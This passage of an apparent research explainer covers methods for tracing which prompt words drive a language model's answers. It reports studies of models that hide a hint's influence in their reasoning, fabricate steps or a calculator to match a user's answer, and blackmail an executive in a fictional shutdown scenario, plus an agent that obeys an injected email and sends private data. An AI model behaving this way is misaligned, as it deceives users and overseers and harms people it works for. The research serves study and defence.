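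People who study neurons already know this. Chris Olah asked how researchers could get from understandable pieces to understanding the whole model in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect understanding neurons to be enough. He predicted on The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will need separate tools for the neurons, for attention, and for the running totals that both add to.

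### Descriptions in ordinary sentences

No person could write millions of neuron descriptions, so AI systems write them. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and summarise what they found, then tested the summaries in several ways. In one test, another model used a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's topic.

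In a harder test, they removed a neuron, which made the model worse, and then filled in activations that a model had predicted from the neuron's description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. The result applies to strong activations, which the descriptions fit best.

A description can also be right about when a neuron is active but miss what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes "John" more likely both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when this neuron is active doesn't include "John", so an engineer who searched the descriptions to find out why the model wrote that name would miss the neuron. Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at what each neuron adds, and found that neurons added two unrelated concepts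 at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Other tools describe a whole list of activations instead of single neurons. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-32B* page links to one kind, natural language autoencoders. These have the same basic design as a sparse autoencoder, but with text in the middle. One model describes the activations in words, and another tries to rebuild them from the description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description has preserved much of the information, but it can still include a false detail that makes little difference to the reconstruction.

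An engineer could have such a tool describe the activations at "is" once with "Dallas" in the prompt and once with "Oakland". If one description mentioned Texas and the other California, she would have a good idea of where to look. She would still have to change those activations and run the model again to find out whether it used that information to reach "Austin".

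## Can the model itself say which words influenced it?

A developer can also ask the model why it gave an answer. It will usually point to some words in the prompt and give a sensible reason. But the model produces this explanation like any other text, and its training data is full of people explaining themselves, so it could write a plausible reason without using any information about how it reached the answer. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. To check this, researchers have to compare the explanation with a separate measurement, and the effect of an ablation is the easiest to measure.

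### Planting a hint

Researchers first run the model on a multiple-choice question. They then add a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B, and run the model again. If the answer changes to B, they conclude that the hint changed it. Finally, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. They usually look at the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. The result is a rate:

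acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning credits the hint / all answers the hint changed

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin's team added features to prompts, such as a supposed expert's answer or a pattern in the positions of the right answers. These features changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned the features.

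Anthropic researchers later tested two models that write long chains of thought in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where one had influenced its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation may not be accurate. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, they appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

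### Results on newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, more than a quarter of those given with a hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

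The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to the model's consistency with an earlier answer, and 53.9% for hints that gave the user's opinion. The second result is especially relevant to ordinary use, because people often mention what they already believe when they ask a question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness also varies with where and how a prompt presents the user's opinion.

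These rates depend heavily on the grader. Young found that three classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints that gave the user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. A sentence such as "the user suggests B, and B does fit the definition" mentions the hint, but graders can reasonably disagree about whether it presents the hint as a reason for the answer.

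Young also ran a keyword search, which found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn that the hint mattered.

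Young also describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A developer who checked only whether it acknowledged harmful hints would greatly overestimate how reliable its explanations are.

Young's figures don't cover the latest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, whose weights are not public. Even a rate of 100% wouldn't show that a model's explanations are reliable. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers out of 400, and the model's reasoning cites the hint as a reason for all 400. The test counts only the 100 changed answers, so the model scores 100%, even though its explanations don't help us find out which answers the hint changed. Good self-reports would also have to be correct about the other 300.

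### A cosine worked out backwards

A hint test can show that something is missing from the model's written reasoning, but not how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and added that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine, at least not directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4.

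The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the result the user suggested to an intermediate value that would produce it. Features for the "4" in the user's hint combined with features for dividing by 5 to activate features for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which led to the 8 in the answer. A reader who checked the step might have thought the model had just rounded, because the true value, in radians, is about 0.76.

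The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", which moved the model's response away from 0.8. They also changed the number in the hint, and the model consistently wrote a chain of thought that ended at the new number.

For comparison, they gave Haiku a problem with the square root of 0.64, which it can calculate. The graph showed it taking the square root of 64, and Haiku reached the correct answer whatever the hint suggested, though with some second-guessing. In a third case, with the hard cosine and no suggested answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, although the method could have missed one.

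Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples with a clear idea of what they would find, so checking them was easier than checking an unfamiliar answer for invented steps. This graph, like the one for Aunt Sally, doesn't show why attention went to the user's number.

### Training a model to predict an ablation

Ablations can show that an explanation is wrong, and they can also provide correct explanations to train a model on. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added a line such as "Hint: A" to the end of multiple-choice questions and recorded how removing it affected the answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict, from the question and the hint, whether the answer would change without the hint and what it would be. The hint changed the answer in about half of the examples, so a model that always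 said the hint mattered would be wrong about half the time.

| Model that makes the prediction | New answer right | Both parts right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 35.3% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 71.6% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 90.6% | 83.4% |

The untrained model is a weak baseline. It predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, and a program that never predicted a change would have been right in roughly half of the cases about whether one occurred. The trained Llama model is a better comparison because it had the same task and the same kind of training, and Qwen beat it by 25 percentage points.

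Li and colleagues attribute this advantage to "privileged access", meaning that a model can use its own internal workings to explain itself better than another model can. They found the same pattern when they asked models to describe internal features or predict the effect of changing an activation. For the hints, however, the advantage might arise because the copy is nearly the same model as the original, so it tends to know the same facts and make the same mistakes. The copy could work out what it would answer without the hint and compare that answer with the hint, using no record of what the hint did. Its prediction would still be useful, but the method would be more like rerunning the model than examining its internal workings.

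The training covered one form of hint in one position, with single-letter answers. A developer can't assume that a model trained this way could also identify the line in a 5,000-word system prompt that made an answer too long. She could collect ablations of her own prompts and train on those, but she would also need enough of them to check the results. Li and colleagues say that self-explanations should always be validated by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

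### Comparing stated reasons with attribution scores

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, tested explanations that a model writes after its answer. Their method doesn't need a planted hint. They use LIME or integrated gradients to score how much each word of the question contributed to the answer. They then ask the model to explain the answer, and score how much each word contributed to the text of the explanation. If the explanation relies on the same words as the answer, the two rankings should be similar. They measure this with a rank correlation:

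ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words, rᵢ is the rank of word i for the answer, and sᵢ is its rank for the explanation. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

In one example, a small Llama model chose "windy" in a question about sails. Neither of two explanations was a close match. The better one, which said that wind fills the sails, had a correlation of 0.25, and the worse one, which emphasised calm seas, had 0.08.

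Llama-3.1-8B wrote five explanations for each of its answers to a set of common-sense questions. The explanations had an average correlation with LIME scores of 0.182. The worst explanation for each answer averaged 0.05, and the best averaged 0.32. Admoni and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of explanations, making the one with the higher correlation more probable and the other less probable. This raised the overall average to 0.206 and the average for the worst explanations to 0.08. Training only on the better explanations lowered the overall average to 0.107.

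The gains are real but small, and they mostly disappeared when the researchers measured them with a different attribution method. LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same explanation highest out of five in only about 20% of cases, the rate expected by chance. A model can therefore learn to write explanations that agree better with one method's scores but show little improvement on another's. The scores also have problems, as with "never" and "fails", so a low correlation could come from a bad explanation or a bad score.

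Three annotators rated 80 explanations for plausibility and gave averages of 2.92 out of 3 before the training and 2.88 after it. The explanations sounded almost perfect even before the training, when their correlation with the answers was low, so a developer who judges them by reading them will probably trust them too much.

### Detecting a planted concept

All these tests compare what a model writes with its behaviour or with scores. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested the more basic question of whether a model can report anything about its own activations. The experiment planted a concept inside the model and asked the model whether it detected one.

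He recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference represents the word's concept. He then added it to the activations while the model answered a prompt about whether it detected an "injected thought". To succeed, the model had to say yes before it mentioned the word, identify the concept and write coherent text.

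Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the pattern was added at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 control trials without an added pattern, it never claimed to detect one. The patterns also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more agreeable.

Such reports can also be wrong. In one trial with the pattern for "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no injected thought, then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed," so the pattern had clearly affected the text. Lindsey also warns that only the detection and the name of the concept have been verified. When the model adds that a thought felt intense or artificial, it may be making that up.

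The prompt also helps the model a lot by telling it what to look for. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, uses a similar prompt that tells the model to expect an injected thought in half of the trials. When Lindsey just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 trials suggested that it had noticed the pattern. A user who asks "Why did you say that?" gives the model no such clue.

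Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain its own answer. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. When he also added the "bread" pattern to the model's activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word. But this second answer was false, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

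These experiments show that a model's report can depend on its internal state, which is necessary for an accurate explanation, but not that a model can trace an answer back to a word in the prompt. A model that detects that "bread" is active would still have to find out which of several thousand tokens activated it and whether it changed the answer.

### Information that the model uses but doesn't report

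Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that it can put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find out which words an activation makes the model likely to say, now or later, they averaged the effect of small changes in that layer over 1,000 texts. The result is a table J for each layer. If h is the list of numbers at some position and u(t) is the row for token t in the model's final table, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

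score of token t = u(t) · Jh

The highest-scoring tokens give a short list of words the model is ready to use, even if none appears in its answer. "J-space" is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that a few such words can describe.

The J-space accounts for only about 6% to 7% of the variation in the pattern for a typical concept, but the model's reports depend on it. In one test, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced that concept with another. The new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they changed only the J-space part of the pattern, compared with 5% when they changed only the rest at the same strength.

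Some of what the model uses to produce its answers never passes through this part. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model said French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages.

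The separation was even clearer with text in lines of a fixed width. The model could break lines in about the right place without any number for the line length appearing in the J-space. When the model was asked for the length, the numbers appeared there and it answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties made it answer "65" but didn't affect where it broke the lines.

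A model can use a property of the prompt correctly but report it incorrectly. Asking it to explain itself may also bring information into the J-space that wasn't there when it wrote the original answer. Small changes in punctuation or spacing might affect an answer through automatic processing. If so, the model would have little information to use when asked about them. This is a guess, because the experiments changed concepts inside the model and didn't ask it about the effect of a particular word. The method also mainly detects concepts that fit in a single token, so it probably misses some of what the model could report.

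Other steps do pass through the J-space. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared there, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such replacements produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

The "Texas" step in the Dallas prompt is of the same kind, so a model might be able to report it. It is less likely to be able to report the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", because Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the things a model can do without its J-space. A model that explained "Austin" by saying that Dallas is in Texas could therefore be describing one route correctly and leaving out the other.

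## What changes when the answer is long or reasoned out first?

The answer "Austin" is a single token, but most answers are hundreds of tokens long, and reasoning models may write thousands more before they answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a word in the original prompt can affect the end of an answer directly, through attention, or indirectly, by changing what the model writes before that point.

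### From one token to a page

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer. Every factor includes the prompt and all the answer tokens the model has already written.

Small effects multiply over a long answer. If removing a word lowers the log probability of every token by 0.01, each token becomes only about 1% less probable, but a 500-token answer becomes about 150 times less probable.

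A large effect can also come from a single early token. Suppose someone asks whether to accept a job, and the model begins with either "Yes" or "It depends". It ends up recommending the job in 90% of runs after "Yes" and 30% after "It depends". Suppose also that a certain word in the prompt raises the chance of "Yes" from 40% to 70% and has no other direct effect. The chance of a recommendation then rises from 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%. An engineer who compared recommendations with the opening held fixed would find that the word had no effect.

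Each of Anthropic's attribution graphs explains one next token, so explaining a 500-token answer would take 500 graphs. Even those would leave out the answers the model could have written if it had started differently.

### Identical prompts, different answers

At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

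All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, up to the words "born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The 992 must have split again later, since no complete answer appeared more than 78 times.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gives exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore considers the common explanation, that the order varies because thousands of parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, incomplete.

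The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can change because other people are using the service at the same moment, even though none of their text enters her prompt. A rounding difference usually matters only when two tokens have almost the same score, but once it changes one token, the rest of the answer builds on the new one.

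To remove the variation, the researchers rewrote the operations that add up many numbers so that they always add them in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The fix slows the model down. In a test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version, which the researchers had not yet put much effort into optimising. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another approach, LLM-42, which generates text in the usual way, checks it and redoes the parts that fail. Its overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need repeatable answers.

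Above a temperature of 0, an engineer who wants repeatable answers must also fix the seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls the sampling but not the rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the rounding can significantly affect sampled text too, though less in short answers, which have fewer tokens that could change.

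With both sources of variation controlled, any difference between two runs must come from the engineer's edit. But the edit may only have decided between two almost equally likely outputs, as the rounding did with "Queens" and "New York City", and a trivial edit might have done the same. To find out what a word usually does, she needs to sample many runs with it and many without it.

### How many runs are enough?

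Suppose a chatbot gives an unwanted answer in 12% of runs when a certain word is in the prompt and in 8% when it isn't. The usual formula for the number of runs of each version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p is 0.12 and q is 0.08. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the word has no effect, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is 7.85 × 0.1792 / 0.0016, or about 880 runs of each version.

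Few people run a prompt 1,760 times to test one word. With 20 runs of each version, the word would look harmful in only about 56% of experiments, the two versions would tie in about 20%, and the prompt without the word would do worse in about 24%. A developer who deletes the word and then sees five good answers in a row learns very little, because the original prompt also gives five good answers in a row 53% of the time.

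Large effects take far fewer runs to detect than small ones. If the word raises the rate from 20% to 50%, about 36 runs of each version are enough, while a difference between 10% and 12% takes about 3,840. So a few trials can show that an instruction changes most answers, but they can't show that a word is harmless or that it causes an occasional failure.

Testing many words makes false alarms more likely. If none of 20 words has any effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. A strict correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the number of runs needed in the 12% and 8% example to about 1,670 per version. Testing the original prompt and 20 shortened ones would then take about 35,000 runs.

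The same arithmetic applies to scores on a set of tasks. If the 3% drop that Anthropic found in the Claude Code case was a fall from 80% to 77%, comparing the two versions on separate samples would take about 2,940 tasks per sample. Giving both versions the same tasks usually lowers that number, because some tasks are easy or hard for both.

### Passing scores back through the answer

An engineer can calculate attribution scores for a single answer instead of rerunning the model thousands of times. The usual methods score each part of the answer against the prompt and add up the results, ignoring how earlier sentences in the answer influence later ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents a method that includes this influence. Its graphs connect pieces of text, whereas Anthropic's connect features inside the model.

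One method uses an ordinary scoring method to score each sentence the model wrote, treating both the prompt and the earlier sentences of the answer as possible sources. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Then it passes each sentence's share back to that sentence's own sources until all of it reaches the prompt.

In an invented problem, Ann has three boxes, each box holds four apples, and she gives away five apples. The model writes "Ann has 12 apples" and then "12 − 5 = 7". Suppose the model's first sentence is credited equally to the first two statements in the problem, and its second is credited 0.3 to the third statement and 0.7 to the model's own first sentence. A method that ignores generated text would give the third statement all the credit for the answer "7". Passing the 0.7 back to the problem gives the first two statements 0.35 each and leaves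 0.3 for the third.

If A is the table of these direct shares, the total along all paths is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The powers of A cover paths with one step, two steps and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested this mainly on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test they put the words "Unrelated sentence." between the statements of maths problems and measured what fraction of the necessary statements scored between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. Their method beat the ordinary one in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40% and a maximum of 134%. But the highest average in any comparison was 0.635, so more than a third of the necessary statements were still outside the range. The test also assumes the model ought to rely about equally on every statement a person would need.

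They describe the method as a simplified model of influence, not a direct reading of the model's internal calculation. When they kept negative scores and didn't rescale, the totals grew out of control and changed sign from step to step. But without negative scores, the graph can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely. Each sentence's shares must also add up to 1 and can go only to earlier text, so the graph credits that text even for a fact the model recalled from training.

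### Rerunning the reasoning from the middle

These scores describe only one of the answers the model might have given. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied the alternatives by resampling, which keeps the reasoning up to some sentence and has the model write the rest again.

They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, 20 in all, with an average of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They reran each solution 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, and kept the reruns in which the new sentence had a different meaning. The importance of the sentence is

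D = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the share of reruns that reach answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. The value is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the answers.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had larger effects than those that carried out a calculation. Other researchers had often measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model and making it answer immediately. Calculations mattered most by that measure, but a calculation may be inevitable once the model has chosen a plan.

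One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and the share of reruns with the right answer rose sharply. An engineer who forced an immediate answer after sentence 13 would have missed that sentence's importance, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

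Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling. The average rank correlation was 0.20, though the correlation was positive for 19 of the 20 solutions. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with answers the model could reach in several ways. The two instructions to be brief raise the same problem, but here the model can also write a missing sentence again later.

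In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the content of a sentence no longer reappeared in the rest of the text. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Sentences about the assistant's own survival disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Macar and colleagues don't take this as proof that self-preservation plays no role inside the models.

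They also tried to prevent the blackmail by inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An engineer who edits the reasoning by hand could therefore underestimate how much that reasoning matters.

### How a hint spreads through the reasoning

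Another experiment in *Thought Branches* traces how words in a prompt affect the model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice questions, always in favour of a wrong option. They found 40 questions on which the model chose that option at least 10 percentage points more often in 100 runs with the hint than in 100 runs without it. For each question, they chose a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into the prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

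In symbols, let x be the prompt with the hint, x′ the prompt without it, r a reasoning text and a the answer. Combining the reasoning from one prompt with the other prompt gives

M = Σ P(r | x) P(a | x′, r)

with the sum over all possible reasoning texts. The difference M − P(a | x′) is the part of the hint's effect that the reasoning carries, and P(a | x) − M is what the hint adds directly. The experiment used one chosen text per question, so it can illustrate the first part but not measure it exactly.

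The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more sentences were copied. The hint had influenced many small choices, which continued to favour its answer after the hint was removed. One such choice was whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint. Some of the rise would have occurred anyway, because the chosen texts all ended in the hinted answer. Texts that reached the same answer without a hint would make a useful comparison.

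The same researchers gave Qwen3-8B eight prompts on which its decisions varied, each asking whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. They changed only the name on the résumé to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. When they compared names suggesting a Black woman with names suggesting a White man, differences in the kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, and the result was significant for five of the eight prompts. For example, sentences calling the candidate overqualified made rejection more likely. The 77.5% figure comes from a regression on complete reasoning texts, so it is weaker evidence of cause than resampling.

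Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the main limitation. A typical solution in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Rerunning it 100 times from each sentence, with about half the text left to write on average, takes roughly 30 million tokens.

### Agents with long histories

An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email program. Its prompt grows with every action and tool result. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, look for the step that led to a particular action. They reveal the history one step at a time and record how much each step raises the log probability of the action:

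gain of step i = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

In the steps with the largest gains, each sentence's score depends on how much the probability falls without that sentence and how well the sentence does alone.

In one case, a user asked an agent to read an email that contained an instruction to send private address data to a stranger, and the agent followed the instruction. The method gave the highest scores to the tool result that contained the email and, within it, to the malicious instruction. In another case, an agent told to be very frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring step was an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

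Qian and colleagues built only eight cases, all with Llama-3.1-70B. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed, but nobody can be sure that the model relied on the same ones. The method's top-scoring sentence matched the annotators' choice 15 times out of 16 (94%), compared with 13 (81%) for deleting one sentence at a time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gains also depend on the order of the steps. If two steps contain the same instruction, the earlier one gets most of the credit.

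*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, with more than 1,300 agent histories. An AI system helped label the main cause of the agent's behaviour in each, and people reviewed the labels. Simple methods based on revealing or deleting steps performed very differently across kinds of history. Each history has only one labelled main cause, partly because annotators would have agreed less often on a set of equal causes, so the labels fit poorly where two steps did the same job.

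All of this takes more computation as the text gets longer. A history of 200,000 tokens is 40 times as long as a 5,000-token system prompt, but full attention compares about 1,600 times as many pairs of positions. At the sentence length in *Thought Anchors*, such a history has nearly 7,000 sentences, so deleting each one and recalculating the probability of a fixed action takes nearly 7,000 runs. Measuring how often the agent behaves differently, at 880 runs per deletion, would take about six million runs. Gradient methods need fewer runs but a lot of memory, and the one Qian and colleagues tried ran out of memory on their long cases.

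Searching by step first takes far fewer runs than scoring every sentence. If the history has 50 steps of 140 sentences, scoring the steps and then the sentences of one step takes about 330 runs. But the engineer will miss a sentence that matters if its step has a low gain.

She also has to decide whether to keep the later steps in the history when she deletes a sentence. If she keeps them, she measures only the direct effect on the final action, and the agent's own notes may still include the deleted sentence's content. If she lets the agent continue from the deletion, it may open different files and get different results. This measures the whole effect, but before every run she has to restore the inbox, files and websites from a copy of their state at that step.

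## Which limits have been proved?

Faster computers would make long answers easier to study, but researchers have proved that certain kinds of explanation cannot work in general, however much computation an engineer uses. Each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the method and the question, so a limit on one method may not apply to another.

### Scores that can't answer every question

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied attribution methods with two common properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

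Suppose an engineer uses such a score to decide whether increasing an input slightly would raise or lower the output. Her detection rate is how often she says "lower" when that is true, and her false-alarm rate is how often she says it when the output would rise. She doesn't know which model she has, so the theorem compares her lowest detection rate over all possible models with her highest false-alarm rate:

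detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate

Someone who ignores the score and tosses a coin has two equal rates, so the score guarantees nothing better than guessing.

When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. Suppose the baseline input is 0 and the actual input is 1, and the output is 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the actual input. In one model, the output rises steadily and keeps rising after the input passes 1. In another, the output reaches 1 when the input is 0.5, falls back to 0.5 when the input is 1, and keeps falling. The input's score is 0.5 in both models, but increasing the input further would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behaviour near the actual input can occur with any score, because changes to the model further from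 that input can adjust the score.

The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously, that the baseline extends outside the region in question, and that the possible models include ones with such bends, as neural networks of moderate size do. The researchers say that a similar proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few values, but don't write it out. The theorem also fits embeddings better than words, because it is unclear which tokens count as "near" to "Dallas". Still, the zero Shapley values of "never" and "fails" are a closely related failure.

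A theorem about the worst possible model might not matter for the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but no text. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

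The same paper proves that testing the specific question can succeed. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the output changes by at least ε when one input varies within a range of δ. She tries n random values in that range. If the output can change by at most L for each unit of input, her detection rate is

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and she never raises a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect the change 92% of the time. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and for ten inputs it takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach 90%.

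An engineer who compares "Dallas" with "Oakland" has only one alternative to test, so two runs give her the exact difference in the probability of "Austin". The theorem allows this measurement, but it prevents her from relying on a single score to answer every question she might have about the word.

Correlated inputs create further limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but it also has a positive result for scores given to groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated. Its core argument relies on there being equally good models that disagree about which input matters more, so a ranking may change when the model is retrained.

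### Why a transformer doesn't add up its words

Many scoring methods describe the output as a sum of fixed amounts, one for each word. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer can't compute such a sum exactly, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first word.

The proof uses a text that repeats one word. Suppose "perfect" adds 1.5 to a score for how positive a review is. Under the additive formula, three in a row give 4.5. In a transformer, attention averages values instead of adding them up, and the average of three identical values is that same value. The neurons therefore receive the same numbers as they would for a single "perfect", and the same happens in every later layer. The model has to give "perfect perfect perfect" the same score as "perfect".

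The proof leaves out position numbers, which would make the copies of a repeated word differ. Leemann and colleagues argue that even with position numbers, a network of reasonable size couldn't learn to undo the averaging for every possible text, but they don't prove this. The proof should also cover newer models that use position only to adjust attention, because any weighted average of identical values equals that value. In practice, a prompt often begins with a special formatting token, so even a prompt that repeats one word usually contains a different token.

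To test models that do use position numbers, the researchers generated texts from ten words, each with a fixed weight, and labelled each text according to the sum of its words' weights. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts, then gave them the word "perfect" repeated different numbers of times. The outputs stayed almost constant as the number of repetitions changed, and extra layers didn't help. Simple networks without attention learned the sum fairly well.

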